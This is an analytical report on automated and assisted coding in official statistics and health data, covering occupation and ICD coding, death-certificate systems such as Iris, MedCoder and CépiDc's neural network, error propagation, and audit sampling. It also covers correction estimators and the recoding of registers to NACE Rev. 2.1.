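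Pollock estimated in a slide deck that people would have to review 10% to 20% of a subset of records, apparently the half that needs a prediction, which would be about 1,500 to 3,000 records a month. Pollock's later slides give the same percentages as a share of "records", which could mean twice as many. An automation rate is hard to use for staff planning unless the agency says what it is a percentage of.

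Automation doesn't always require a classifier. For the 2024 European Working Conditions Survey, the EU agency Eurofound coded education using existing tables that match national qualifications to international education levels (Eurofound, *European Working Conditions Survey 2024*, 2026). Once the national qualification is known, the table gives the code without any judgement about wording. Eurofound asked about occupation and sector in open questions, and coded occupation to four digits and sector to three. Its automated coding of education is therefore little evidence of how well a computer would code job descriptions in many languages.

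In October 2025, Zimbabwe's statistical office, ZIMSTAT, introduced a tool that matches job titles and descriptions to the international classification of occupations and gives the three best codes with a confidence score for each. Staff adopt the high-confidence codes, verify those with moderate confidence and review the rest in depth (Munongerwa, 2025, *Automating Occupation Coding in Zimbabwe*). The tool works only in English and has trouble with typing errors, vague titles and local job terms.

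In Munongerwa's example of a group of maize farm workers, the tool scores crop farm labourers at 0.85, field crop growers at 0.72 and livestock farm labourers at 0.60. These scores add up to 2.17, so they can't be probabilities that each code is the single right one, and ZIMSTAT would have to recalibrate them before using them in a cost calculation. The top code matched the manual one, but one match doesn't show that the tool is generally accurate. Munongerwa reports no error rate and, on time saved, says only that weeks of work now take minutes.

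The Australian Bureau of Statistics offers automatic coding as a service to other organisations. Its classifier is a support vector machine that follows the levels of the occupation classification. It can code a single answer while someone fills in an online form, or millions of records in a batch. By September 2025, six government agencies and eight other organisations were using it, and the Bureau planned to use it for the 2026 census. Users report less clerical work, and the Bureau expects staff to spend more time on quality checks and analysis. The Bureau also warns that ambiguous answers may produce "unexpected results", but its published descriptions don't include an error rate.

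Queensland's statistical office said the service coded 100,000 records in five minutes, while staff would have needed weeks. The five minutes covers only the computer's part of the job. If staff had to check 10% of those records at one minute each, they would still need about 167 hours. To measure the saving, an agency could randomly divide a batch of records between the old process and the new one, count all staff time in both, and have experts code a sample from each without seeing the earlier codes. None of these agencies appears to have published such a trial.

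## What happened where codes decide payments or feed medical records?

A person in a labour force survey needs only one occupation code. But a hospital stay can need from 1 to 20 diagnosis codes, out of about 69,000 in the clinical edition of ICD-10, according to *Training a Deep Contextualized Language Model for International Classification of Diseases*. The coder reads a discharge summary of perhaps a few hundred words, which doesn't state how many codes are needed. Leaving out a patient's diabetes is as much an error as coding a disease the patient doesn't have.

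The codes also affect hospitals' income, because many countries pay hospitals by diagnosis-related group. The primary diagnosis, the main reason for the admission, places the stay in a broad disease category, and the secondary diagnoses help determine the payment group within it. Each group has a relative weight, so a hospital earns about twice as much for a stay with a weight of 1.2 as for one with a weight of 0.6.

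### Why one confidence score is not enough

A classifier might assign five codes to a record, each with a 97% chance of being right. If its errors are independent, the chance that all five are right is 0.97⁵ = 0.86. The classifier has also left out thousands of codes. If 100 of them each have a 0.2% chance of belonging to the record, the chance that none of them does is 0.998¹⁰⁰ = 0.82. The chance that the record is both correct and complete is then 0.86 × 0.82 = 0.70, although every code on it scored 0.97. More than half of the risk comes from omitted codes, which the scores of the assigned codes don't reflect. In practice the calculation is harder because diseases such as diabetes and kidney failure often occur together, so their codes aren't independent.

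A hospital therefore has to decide what its confidence score should measure. For payment, the chance that the primary diagnosis is right matters most, but a researcher studying diabetes needs complete secondary diagnoses. A record can easily score well on one measure and badly on the other.

Shortlists have a similar problem. A coder who needs one code can stop reading after finding it, but one who needs an unknown number has to judge every candidate and then consider which codes are missing. If each correct code has a 90% chance of being on the list, a patient who needs six codes will have all of them listed only 53% of the time (0.9⁶). Easy-ICD, the tool in the Scandinavian trial, offers five to seven suggestions, which can't cover a record that needs 20 codes.

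Showing a separate shortlist for each diagnosis mentioned in the text probably helps, because the coder can then see which passages still lack a code. However, a diagnosis the software missed would get no list.

### 160,000 codes in a Chinese hospital

Daping Hospital in Chongqing avoided much of this difficulty because its doctors already wrote each patient's diagnoses as a list, averaging about six entries. The hospital coded each entry separately, as Zhou, Cheng and colleagues (2020) describe in *Construction of a semi-automatic ICD-10 coding system*. Programmers and coders wrote search patterns for common diseases, so that different wordings led to the same code. Entries that matched no pattern, or more than one, went to a coder.

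The system assigned more than 160,000 codes in the 16 months from October 2017. In the two test periods, which covered 14 of those months, 89% and 88% of the automatic codes were correct. But the system coded only about 22% of all entries. It had patterns for 950 of the hospital's more than 8,000 codes, and it ran only twice a day, so coders had often dealt with an entry before the system processed it.

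Zhou and colleagues report that manual coding took nearly 100 times as long as automatic coding. The comparison leaves out the time coders spent checking every automatic code. About 11% of those codes were wrong, so the hospital could hardly have dropped the check.

An earlier test of another Chinese method suggested that checking might be unnecessary. *A hierarchical method to automatically encode Chinese diagnoses through semantic similarity estimation* reports that the method could code nearly four-fifths of diagnoses automatically, with an F1 score of 97.4%. The test set consisted of separate diagnoses, so the result doesn't show how many whole records the method would have coded correctly.

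### A Taiwanese hospital's payment groups

At Kaohsiung Medical University Chung-Ho Memorial Hospital, a classifier read discharge summaries and suggested codes, and coders entered the final ones. The classifier was a neural network trained on about 110,000 of the hospital's summaries. In *Application of Clinical Department–Specific AI-Assisted Coding Using Taiwan Diagnosis-Related Groups*, Lu, Liou and colleagues (2025) studied its first three months of use, from February to April 2023, and ran the suggested and final codes through the national insurer's payment software.

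In development, the network had a precision of 0.55 and a recall of 0.82. At those rates, a patient with six correct codes would get about nine suggestions, five of them correct. The coder would have to reject the other four and find the missing code without help.

The study covers 2,632 of the hospital's 15,756 discharges in those months. It leaves out patients who had procedures, so it gives little idea of how the classifier would do on most surgical stays. The classifier's codes compared with the coders' as follows:

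| Result | Records | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All codes right | 437 | 17% |
| Primary diagnosis included, but a secondary diagnosis wrong | 1,308 | 50% |
| Primary diagnosis missing | 743 | 28% |
| No code right | 144 | 5% |

With automatic coding, five of every six records would therefore have had at least one error, and about a third would have lacked the primary diagnosis.

Results varied greatly between specialties. For the broad disease category, kappa was 0.87 for infectious diseases and 0.85 for respiratory diseases, but only 0.51 for endocrine diseases and 0.30 for eye diseases. The classifier placed 310 stays under circulatory diseases, compared with 184 by coders, and 237 under endocrine diseases, compared with 132 by coders. It may have mistaken common long-term conditions, such as high blood pressure and diabetes, for the reason for admission.

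Such errors change the payment. These are the average relative weights in some of the departments:

| Department | Records | Classifier's codes | Coders' codes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General paediatrics | 299 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Chest medicine | 181 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Cardiology | 177 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Neurology | 366 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| Neurosurgery | 151 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Rehabilitation | 47 | 0.85 | 1.21 |
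| Cardiovascular surgery | 24 | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| Ear, nose and throat | 53 | 0.57 | 0.51 |

With all departments weighted by their number of records, the classifier's codes would have reduced the total by about 6.5%. Part of this reduction may come from 65 stays for which its codes led to no disease category.

Lu and colleagues suggest using the classifier in departments where the weights did not differ significantly, such as cardiology, nephrology and urology. This is a weak test because a department with very few records can pass it, as plastic surgery did with nine. Even in a large department, errors that raise the weight can cancel out errors that lower it, so the average can be right when many of the codes are wrong. A hospital would do better to choose departments by the share of records with the right primary diagnosis and payment group.

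Better summaries might help as much as a better classifier. In cardiovascular surgery, the classifier missed the main diagnosis in 12 of 24 records. Some doctors had mixed test results or earlier treatments into the discharge diagnosis, and one had not made clear which part of the body was affected. Pregnancy and injury cases have special rules that can require reading the whole medical record, which the classifier did not do.

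The study put the coders' own error rate at 1.9%, which is probably too low. Coders verified the classifier's output, so it could have influenced them. The researchers re-examined records only where the two disagreed, so a mistake that both made would have gone unnoticed. The paper also concludes that the system reduces working time, although the researchers did not measure it. As evidence of a lighter workload, the paper cites the protocol of the Scandinavian trial, which describes the planned experiment.

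Neither hospital accepted the classifier's codes without review, and no hospital or auditor appears to have published an error rate for unreviewed hospital codes. However, auditors have found serious problems in ordinary coding. Chomutare and colleagues cite a Norwegian audit of selected records from 2017 in which up to 40% of main diagnoses for lung diseases were wrong, and a Swedish figure of 22% for hospital cancer care. Junior doctors often do the coding in Scandinavia, so these figures may be a poor guide to error rates in countries with professional coders. Still, a hospital should measure its current error rate before it rejects a classifier as too inaccurate.

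### Death certificates: long experience with automatic coding

National offices have coded death certificates automatically for decades. A certificate lists several conditions. The office must code each one and identify the underlying cause, the disease or injury that started the chain of events leading to death. Zambetta, Razakamanana and colleagues (2023), in a methodological note on French death certificates, give the example of a woman whose certificate lists cardiorespiratory arrest (R09.2), pleural effusion (J90), lung metastases (C78.0) and breast cancer (C50.9). The underlying cause is breast cancer.

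Many countries code death certificates with the program Iris, which looks up each expression in a dictionary and then applies international decision tables to select the underlying cause of death. If it can't code an expression or select a cause, the certificate goes to a person. This rule needs no confidence score. It catches many omissions because every condition written on the certificate should have a code, a built-in check that discharge summaries lack.

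Iris works in any language, but each country has to supply the dictionary. *Automated coding and selection of causes of death in Peru* reports that Peru's version has 12,246 terms based on what its doctors wrote. *The Swedish cause of death register* reports that the program codes about 50% of certificates in Sweden, and *Enhancing Australian Mortality Data to Meet Future Health Information Demands* gives a figure of around 65% for doctor-certified deaths in Australia. *Linking death registration and survey data* describes an Irish research project in which Iris coded only 18% of 1,605 diagnostic expressions. The Irish figure counts expressions instead of certificates, but it suggests that one country's automation rate may not hold elsewhere.

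The United States automates more. The National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS) replaced a 1980s system with MedCoder in June 2022. According to NCHS's *MedCoder* page, a machine-learning model codes the common causes, while the old rules still select the underlying cause. The automation rate is about 85% according to Anderson (2023), in *Implementation of ICD 11 for Mortality Reporting in the US*, and nearly 90% according to CDC's *A Timelier Understanding of Death*.

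The size of the improvement depends on which figure is used for the old system. HHS's *MedCoder*, an entry in the US health department's list of its AI systems, reports that the old system coded 70% to 75% of records, while NCHS's *Strengthening the Data Infrastructure for Outcomes Research on Mortality* (2023) gives 79% for 2018. The gain could therefore be about 6 to 20 percentage points. These publications give no error rate for either system.

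The old system did much worse than its average on drug overdose deaths, coding only 33% of them automatically in 2018. People had to code the rest, which added days to weeks when health officials urgently needed the figures. A threshold can thus delay the cases that matter most. For MedCoder, NCHS built a drug database that includes the misspellings found on death certificates, and the system now identifies drugs before it assigns the cause of death. NCHS doesn't give a new automation rate for overdoses.

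MedCoder sends people the complex causes of death and those it often miscodes. An office can use a rule like this even when its classifier's confidence scores are unreliable, but only if it already knows which kinds of cases the classifier gets wrong.

### How France chooses which certificates people code

France's cause-of-death centre, CépiDc, turned to a neural network because it had too few coders. Its rule-based system, Iris, left about 220,000 certificates a year uncoded, and the coding team could handle only about 100,000. Martin, Zambetta and colleagues report in *Combining deep neural networks, a rule-based expert system and targeted manual coding* that the network coded 34% of the certificates for 2018 and 2019, people coded 3%, and Iris coded the rest. The network has 96 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, because the centre wanted to train and run it on its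 own computers.

By the 2023 deaths, people were coding a larger share again. Boulet, Hebbache and colleagues (2025), in *Rapport de production sur les causes médicales de décès survenus en 2023*, report these figures:

| How the death was coded | Deaths | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Iris | 399,000 | 62% |
| Neural network | 133,000 | 21% |
| People | 95,000 | 15% |
| No certificate received | 13,000 | 2% |

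About half of the manually coded certificates were random samples, which the centre also uses to train and test the network. Most of the others went to people because the network's predictions looked doubtful.

CépiDc identifies doubtful predictions by estimating the chance that the network's underlying cause matches the one that Iris and the coders would have chosen. The estimate is based on the network's own probability, the predicted cause, the patient's age and sex, the length of the certificate, and whether Iris's rules lead to the same underlying cause. Within each broad group of causes, coders start with the least certain certificates and continue until an estimated 97% of the deaths in the group belong there.

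Coding 9,519 certificates was enough to bring every group to 94%, and each percentage point after that required more certificates than the one before. Going from 94% to 95% took another 4,599, from 95% to 96% took 7,743, and from 96% to 97% took 12,593.

The 97% target counts all codes from Iris and from people as right, so the network's own codes can be less accurate than that. If the network codes 21% of a group, about 14% of its codes could be in the wrong group without breaking the target (0.03 / 0.21). For 2018 and 2019, the detailed underlying cause matched that of a traditional campaign for 93.4% of all certificates, but for 84% of those that people would traditionally have coded, even after coders had dealt with some of the most doubtful ones.

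A precision target also doesn't detect deaths that the system wrongly leaves out of a group. In the 2018–2019 evaluation, 87% of the deaths that the system placed under "other external causes" belonged there, but it found only 55% of the deaths in that group and undercounted the group by 37%. The missing deaths were in other groups, so checking the deaths assigned to "other external causes" could not find them. An office that sets a precision target for each group should therefore set a recall target too.

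CépiDc scores the other conditions on the certificate separately, so a certificate can need a human coder even when its underlying cause is almost certain. This score predicts how closely the network's sequence of codes would match a coder's, using BLEU, a measure from machine translation. CépiDc sends the lowest-scoring certificates to people. The number sent depends on how much the team can handle, not on an accuracy target, and in 2023 the team ran out of time for 2,576 of the 10,296 certificates selected.

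Some certificates go to human coders however confident the network is. Coders handle deaths that mention HIV or AIDS, maternal deaths and certain deaths of children if Iris has not coded them. They also review deaths where the network finds tuberculosis but the final underlying cause is something else. This fits the cost rule for thresholds, since a wrong code is more serious in these cases.

France hasn't combined the network with a shortlist. When coders check its work, their software shows the predicted underlying cause but not the other predicted codes. Boulet and colleagues say that such checks are in practice manual coding. The network therefore saves hardly any time except on certificates that it codes without human review.

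### Drug names in safety reports

Reports of side effects list the drugs a patient took, often with abbreviations, misspellings or ambiguous brand names. Coders match each name to an entry in a drug dictionary, WHODrug Global. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden, which maintains the dictionary, also offers a program, WHODrug Koda, that does the matching automatically.

Meldau, of the same centre, reports that Koda coded 89% of the drug names in side-effect reports, while a program that looked only for exact matches coded 61%. Koda therefore left 11% of the names for people to code, instead of 39%. Its accuracy was 97%, with two teams of expert coders judging the disputed codes. If the 97% applies to the automatic codes, about 2.7 of every 100 drug names would get a wrong code that nobody reviews.

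The program's maker ran the evaluation, so an independent test would be valuable. But the result is plausible, because this task is much easier than coding a discharge summary. The drug name is already separate from the rest of the report, and it needs one dictionary entry. Koda was designed for clinical trials but did about as well on side-effect reports, whereas ONS's occupation models lost accuracy on new surveys. Drug names probably vary less between sources than job descriptions do.

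Safety databases use a different dictionary, MedDRA, to code side effects. Koda's figures don't apply to that task, where the coder has to interpret a description of what happened to the patient.

### Do payments influence which suggestions coders accept?

Hospitals have a financial motive to prefer some codes to others. Lu and colleagues list optimising payment groups among the pressures on coders, and say that administrators' goal for AI-assisted coding is the best operating revenue. A coder under such pressure might too readily accept suggestions that raise the payment and check those that lower it more carefully. The resulting errors would mostly raise payments, unlike those from ordinary automation bias.

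None of the hospital studies measured whether this happens. In Kaohsiung, the coders' codes had higher weights than the classifier's, but that isn't evidence of bias, because the classifier often missed the primary diagnosis and the coders may have corrected its errors.

Codes could also be biased without being wrong. Under the coding rules that Lu and colleagues describe, if a hospital treats several diseases during one stay, the coder may choose any of them as the primary diagnosis. A hospital could always choose the one that pays the most, and an audit that looked only for errors wouldn't detect this. Automatic coding wouldn't necessarily solve the problem, since a classifier trained on the hospital's past codes would learn to make the same choice.

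A hospital could test whether payment biases its coders if it recorded every suggestion and what the coder did with it, as the Scandinavian trial did. Other coders, who could not see the payment weights, would then recode a sample of the records where the original coder had changed the suggestion. If they upheld a much smaller share of the changes that raised the payment than of those that lowered it, the payment had probably influenced the original coders. They would also need to recode some records where the suggestion was accepted, because a coder can favour the hospital by not correcting a mistake that raises the payment.

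### Who answers for a wrong code?

These publications show who makes the final decision, but none establishes who is legally liable. In Chongqing and Kaohsiung a coder made that decision, and so could be blamed when the classifier left out a code and the omission was hard to notice. A record of the suggestions would at least show whether the classifier proposed the wrong code, omitted the right one, or made a correct suggestion that the coder rejected.

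With automatic coding, no one sees the case, so only the organisation that chose the classifier and its threshold can be responsible for the code. CépiDc accepts this most explicitly for sensitive deaths, which it says it must guarantee are coded correctly. Its database also records how each certificate was coded, so researchers can separate the network's codes from those of Iris and the coders. The US health department classifies MedCoder as affecting neither people's rights nor their safety. That classification is easier to defend for national death statistics than for hospital records, where a wrong code can change a payment and remain in the patient's file.

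## What do the remaining errors do to the results, and how can they be found?

Most users of coded data look at totals, changes over time, or whether people in certain jobs fall ill more often, rather than at individual codes. Two designs with the same error rate can distort these results by very different amounts, depending on which wrong codes they assign.

### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

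Suppose a survey covers 10,000 bookkeepers and 10,000 accounting clerks, and 5% of the 20,000 codes are wrong.

| | True number | Errors in both directions | All errors in one direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bookkeepers | 10,000 | about 10,000 | 9,000 |
| Accounting clerks | 10,000 | about 10,000 | 11,000 |
| Wrong codes | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

If the errors are scattered, about 500 people from each group end up in the other. These errors mostly cancel out, so chance would usually shift the totals by fewer than 60. If every error is a bookkeeper coded as a clerk, both totals are off by 10%.

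Lyberg calls wrong codes gross errors and the errors left in a table after they cancel net errors. In his experience, gross errors mostly cancel in overall tables, but systematic errors can seriously distort the results. Errors by many coders tend to scatter, while a classifier always gives the same text the same code. But coders also share conventions, and those who see the same shortlist may all accept the same wrong suggestion. Errors made with a shortlist therefore probably cancel less than those of manual coding but more than those of automatic coding.

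Errors cancel only if there are as many in one direction as in the other, and equal error rates don't ensure that when one group is much larger. In *A Bayesian Approach for Accurate Classification-Based Aggregates*, Meertens, Diks and colleagues (2019) imagine 100,000 companies, of which 10,000 run webshops. A classifier misses 1% of the webshops and wrongly flags 0.5% of the other companies, so it counts 9,900 + 450 = 10,350. It classifies 99.45% of the companies correctly but overstates the number of webshops by 3.5%. Classifying ten times as many companies wouldn't reduce that percentage.

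### Problems that the totals hide

A coding fault at ONS barely changed the broad totals. When ONS switched its surveys to a new occupation classification in 2021, it mishandled the extra details that separate similar index entries. For example, a financial accountant in a coal mine belongs to one occupation if qualified and another if not. According to ONS's *The impact of miscoding of occupational data* (2022), correcting the fault would change the major groups by only −0.2% to +0.3%. But 209 of the 412 detailed codes were potentially highly affected, meaning the extra details could matter for more than half of the people in them. ONS (2023) released the revision in July 2023, after two postponements.

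Lyberg describes a health study that uses census codes to find miners, stone-cutters and house-painters. The researchers can remove people who turn out to have other jobs, though this takes time and money. They can't find the miners whose census codes are wrong.

False positives and misses that nearly cancel out in a total can still bias an estimated effect, however large the sample. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) examines a classifier that made about 2,700 false positives and 2,500 misses on LinkedIn postings, so its total was off by only about 200. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023) shows with real online comments that wrong codes can exaggerate a relationship, not only weaken it as many researchers assume, and that systematic errors can push an estimate in any direction.

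### False career changes

Someone who stays in the same job but gets the right code one year and a wrong one the next appears to have changed occupation. Errors in opposite directions don't cancel in a count of moves, because each adds a false move. Lyberg cites a 1965 study of a Swedish labour force survey in which only 40% of the recorded moves between major occupation groups were real. At the two-digit level, 30% were. For industry, the figures were 46% and 34%.

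Even a low error rate can produce such results. Suppose 5% of people really change groups, and coders miscode 4% of people in each of two rounds. About 7.8% of those who stay get at least one wrong code. This adds 7.4 false moves per 100 people to the 5 real ones, so only 40% of the recorded moves are real.

*Confused about Careers?* (Carrillo-Tudela, Darougheh and Visschers, 2025) uses a 1994 change in the US Current Population Survey to estimate how often coders confuse each pair of occupations. Before the change, coders coded everyone's job from scratch each month. Afterwards, the survey kept the old code unless people reported a new employer or new duties, and apparent monthly moves between occupations fell by more than 80%.

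Let Γ be a table that gives the chance that someone in occupation i gets code j. If coders code an unchanged job twice, its description passes through this table twice, so the table of false moves is

T = Γ × Γ.

The researchers estimated T from the moves that disappeared in 1994, then took its matrix square root to get Γ. In this survey and a similar one, coders chose the wrong major group about 10% of the time, so about 20% of people who had kept the same occupation appeared to change group. With three-digit codes, the correction cut the yearly share of people changing occupation from about 45% to 22%. Among people who moved directly to a new employer, it cut the share much less, from about 60% to between 45% and 50%. Nearly half of them really had changed occupation, and a wrong code for these people usually misstated the occupation they left or entered instead of creating a false change.

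The method assumes that coders mistake code i for code j as many times as they mistake j for i. That may be roughly true of people, but it would not hold for a classifier that codes bookkeepers as clerks and seldom codes clerks as bookkeepers.

For measuring change, however, a consistent mistake does less harm than a random one. A bookkeeper who gets code 4121 in both years is not counted as having changed occupation. *Collecting and Using Industry and Occupation Data*, a US guide for health researchers, lists this consistency among the advantages of automatic coding. Automatic coding could therefore give worse totals than manual coding but better estimates of mobility. The advantage shrinks if people describe the same job differently, and it can disappear when the office replaces its classifier, because thousands of unchanged jobs may then get new codes at once. An office should run both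 the old and new classifiers on the same answers before it compares the years.

### Exposure at work

Health researchers often need a job code only to find out what a person was exposed to. They look the code up in a job-exposure matrix, a table that gives the usual exposure to dust, solvents, pesticides and so on in each occupation. Wan, Ge and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Coding of Job Descriptions From a General Population Study*, tested three automatic tools on AsiaLymph's roughly 36,000 jobs. They measured agreement on 12 exposures with a version of kappa called PABAK, which for a choice between "exposed" and "unexposed" equals 2p₀ − 1, where p₀ is the share of jobs with the same answer. The last column follows from that formula:

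| Tool | Same four-digit code | Median PABAK | Same exposure status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AUTONOC | 20% | 0.69 | about 85% |
| CASCOT | 26% | 0.78 | about 89% |
| LabourR | 18% | 0.70 | about 85% |

Exposure estimates agreed far more often than the codes did, because a wrong code often belongs to a job with similar exposures. Human coders had put 2,551 jobs under "market gardeners and crop growers" (6110), and none of the tools gave any of them that code. The comparison is partly unfair, because 6110 appears to be the three-digit group 611 with a zero added, and a tool that always picks a four-digit occupation can't produce it. But CASCOT put 69% of these jobs under "market-oriented crop and animal producers" (6130). Together with the jobs it correctly coded as 6130, that gives the category about 2,000 people instead of 295. This would make a count of occupations badly wrong but might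 hardly change an estimate of pesticide exposure.

A high PABAK doesn't guarantee a good health study. Suppose 5% of jobs involve herbicides, and a tool flags 80% of those jobs but also 2% of the others. It is right about 97.1% of jobs, which gives a PABAK of 0.94, the value that CASCOT and LabourR reached for herbicides. Yet about a third of the jobs it flags don't involve herbicides (1.9% of all jobs, out of 5.9% flagged). If herbicides double the risk of a disease, the study would show an increase of only about 66% instead of 100%.

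Wan and colleagues point out that researchers can correct a tool's systematic errors all at once by recoding the data with a better version, but researchers first have to find those errors.

### What an office misses when coders see only doubtful cases

In a threshold design, coders see only the answers with low scores, so the office learns a lot about the classifier's doubtful predictions but nothing about its mistakes among the answers with high scores.

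Performance figures from such a selection can be badly wrong. In one test in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026), 23.4% of the right answers were hidden, and recall calculated from the visible answers alone was 47.3 percentage points too low. Correcting for the missing answers reduced the gap to 0.8 points.

The selection also biases retraining. Suppose 1,000 people write "teacher". In 900 cases the employer's name contains "primary school", and the classifier automatically codes them as primary teachers. Coders handle the other 100 and find 40 primary and 60 secondary teachers. A new classifier trained only on the coders' cases will tend to code "teacher" as secondary, although 94% of the 1,000 teach in primary schools. Adding the automatic codes to the training data would restore the proportions, but would also train the new classifier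 on the old one's mistakes. *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (2026) finds that audits that favour certain cases create this kind of feedback bias even before the data change.

The remedy is to audit a random sample of both the automated cases and the coders' cases. The auditors shouldn't see the assigned code, the score, or whether a person or the classifier chose the code. If the audit also serves a study of disease, they shouldn't see the diagnosis either, because *Who Is the Regression About?* warns that readers assign codes differently when they can see the outcome.

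A simple random sample can miss rare but important errors. In the webshop example, the classifier misses 100 of 100,000 companies, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain about one of them. An office can sample suspicious groups more heavily if it records each case's chance of selection and weights the case by the inverse of that chance. Suppose it audits 1,200 of 60,000 automated cases and 1,200 of 40,000 coders' cases. Each audited case then represents 50 automated cases or about 33 coders' cases. If the error rates are 6% for automated cases and 12% for coders' cases, the overall rate is 0.6 × 6% + 0.4 × 12% = 8.4%, not the 9% that an unweighted count would give.

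### How many cases an audit needs

Say an office accepts an error rate of 6% and wants to notice if the true rate is 8%. It allows a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The number of cases it needs is

n = [1.96 × √(0.06 × 0.94) + 0.84 × √(0.08 × 0.92)]² / 0.02² ≈ 1,200.

Comparing two measured rates, such as this year's and last year's, takes about 2,550 cases in each sample because both rates vary by chance. The office also needs about as many cases for each stream or occupation it wants to judge separately.

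*Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) reports a similar scale of checking in an experiment on picture labels, 8.09% of which were wrong. Two versions of its auditing method needed medians of 1,394 and 1,539 checks to estimate the error rate to within two percentage points. The textbook formula gives only about 700, but it assumes the auditor fixes the sample size in advance. The paper's method lets the auditor look at the result after every check and stop when the estimate is precise enough.

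Auditing 1,200 cases from each stream, with two independent coders per case, would take about 111 hours at the average speed of the French coders who worked without suggestions. Auditors also make mistakes, and if they miscode 3% of the cases that the office coded correctly, a true error rate of 6% will look like almost 9%.

### Correcting totals, and when the correction fails

An office can use the audit to correct its totals without finding every wrong code. *Improving the output quality of official statistics based on machine learning algorithms* (Meertens, Diks and colleagues, 2021) compares two ways to do this. With the calibration estimator, the office estimates what share of the cases assigned each code truly belongs to each category. With the misclassification estimator, it estimates how often the classifier gets each true category wrong, then uses those error rates to infer the true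 totals from the classifier's counts. If the audit is a random sample of the current population, the calibration estimator is more accurate.

But the calibration estimator's shares become outdated when the population changes. Suppose the 10,000 webshops grow to 20,000 and the classifier works exactly as before. It now counts 19,800 webshops correctly and 400 other cases by mistake, for a total of 20,200. With last year's shares, the calibration estimator turns this into about 19,400, which is further from the true number than the uncorrected count. The misclassification estimator gives the correct number, (20,200 − 500) / 0.985 = 20,000.

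The misclassification estimator's weakness is that it can go badly wrong when the audit is small. In another example by Meertens and colleagues, an audit of ten companies leads to an estimate of −75 webshops. With hundreds of occupations, most pairs of codes will appear in the audit rarely or never, so this kind of correction is realistic mainly for broad groups or a few large occupations. An office needs a new audit sample for the calibration estimator whenever the population may have shifted, but it can reuse the old sample for the misclassification estimator as long as the classifier still gets each true category wrong as often as before.

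### Looking for likely mistakes

Random audits give a good estimate of the error rate but find few of the errors. *A Model-Assisted Approach for Finding Coding Errors in Manual Coding* (2021) starts with a random set of answers that two people have coded. A model learns from these which answers are likely to be miscoded, then ranks the answers that only one person has coded. A second coder checks the highest-ranked ones. On three data sets, this found two to three times as many errors as random checks. At an error rate of 6%, 500 random checks would find about 30 errors, and 500 targeted checks perhaps 60 to 90. The office still needs the random checks to estimate its overall error rate.

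Language changes too, and a classifier trained on old answers may miscode new job titles. INSEE acknowledges that it first put a classifier of company activities into production with no monitoring or test data. INSEE's *Retraining strategies for an economic activity classification model* describes a newer system that tracks accuracy every month. INSEE considers retraining twice a year reasonable because the changes are small. Unusual shifts in the data, repeated complaints from companies or a change in coding concepts can trigger extra retraining.

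AIML4OS's *Monitoring*, from a European project on machine learning in official statistics, describes how Statistics Austria compares each new version of its classifier with the previous one. The agency reports how often the two versions agree, how each distributes cases over the one-digit codes, and how each handles texts that people find hard. Even with 97% agreement, the versions would give different codes to 30,000 cases in a million, and the agreement rate alone doesn't show which version is right.

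Calibration can drift while the overall error rate looks stable, so the office should also compare scores with measured accuracy among audited cases in each score range. With 200 audited cases near a score of 0.85, the measured accuracy is uncertain by about plus or minus five percentage points, so the office will quickly detect only a large drift.

### Recoding business registers to NACE Rev. 2.1

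Revising a classification makes old training data partly obsolete. The European Union's classification of economic activities, NACE, recently changed from Rev. 2 to Rev. 2.1, and statistical offices had to recode their business registers. In France, INSEE's *NACE Rév. 2.1 update* counts 551 old codes that map to exactly one new code and 181 that could map to several. A computer can convert the 551 using a table, but converting the other 181 requires information about what each company does.

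*A Potential Quality Assurance of the Re-coding to NACE Rev. 2.1*, by Kasche, Widén and colleagues, describes how Sweden combined several methods. A language model compares a company's description with the definitions of the codes. If the text is missing or poor, another model predicts the code from data such as the company's accounts and the occupations of its staff. Companies can also choose their own codes online, and coders handle selected cases.

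In the previous revision, when Statistics Sweden had no other way to code a company, it assigned the most common successor of the company's old code. Suppose 70% of the companies in an old category belong in new code A and 30% in B. Putting them all in A gives 70% of them the right code but leaves B empty. Assigning A and B at random in the right proportions gives nearly correct totals, but only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of companies get the right code. A register that authorities also use for individual companies needs both accurate totals and accurate individual codes.

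Kasche and colleagues therefore propose measuring accuracy for individual companies and, separately, the percentage error in the totals for companies, employees and revenue. They suggest limiting this error to 5% for NACE divisions and important detailed codes, and to 10% for the rest. Under the 5% limit, the scattered errors in the table of bookkeepers and clerks would pass and the one-directional errors would fail, although accuracy is the same in both cases.

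To estimate these measures, the office can rely on the model's test results or have people code a sample. Kasche and colleagues consider relying on the test results too risky for the most important cases, because new data may differ from the test data. The sample can include more of the uncertain predictions, and two people code each company independently and settle any disagreement. Coded cases from non-random sources mainly help to find systematic errors. The process also treats codes from the companies as true, which seems optimistic because people often code their own jobs differently from the office. Statistics Sweden put the process into practice in the first half of 2025, according to the conference abstract *Quality Assurance of the Re-coding to NACE Rev. 2.1* (2025), which gives no error rates.

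Nielsen, Møller and colleagues report in *Nordic Approaches to AI-Supported Economic Activity Classification after NACE Rev. 2.1* that Finland tested two systems, a model trained on coded examples and a large language model, and that both reached about 72% accuracy. They conclude that such models should supplement controlled coding, not replace it. INSEE used language models as additional annotators to help rebuild about two million training records, and reports that a classifier trained on these records performed about as well as the old one. However, if the same language models also supplied the test codes, that result partly measures how well the classifier reproduces those models' coding.

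Denmark, Sweden and Finland also keep producing old codes for several years so that users can follow long time series. They mostly convert each new code to the old code that most often matched it, which creates the same problem in reverse. If two old categories merged into one new code, the conversion assigns every company to the larger old category. Finland coded each establishment in both classifications for one year, so it can measure this error for that year. That measurement will become less reliable as the mix of businesses changes.
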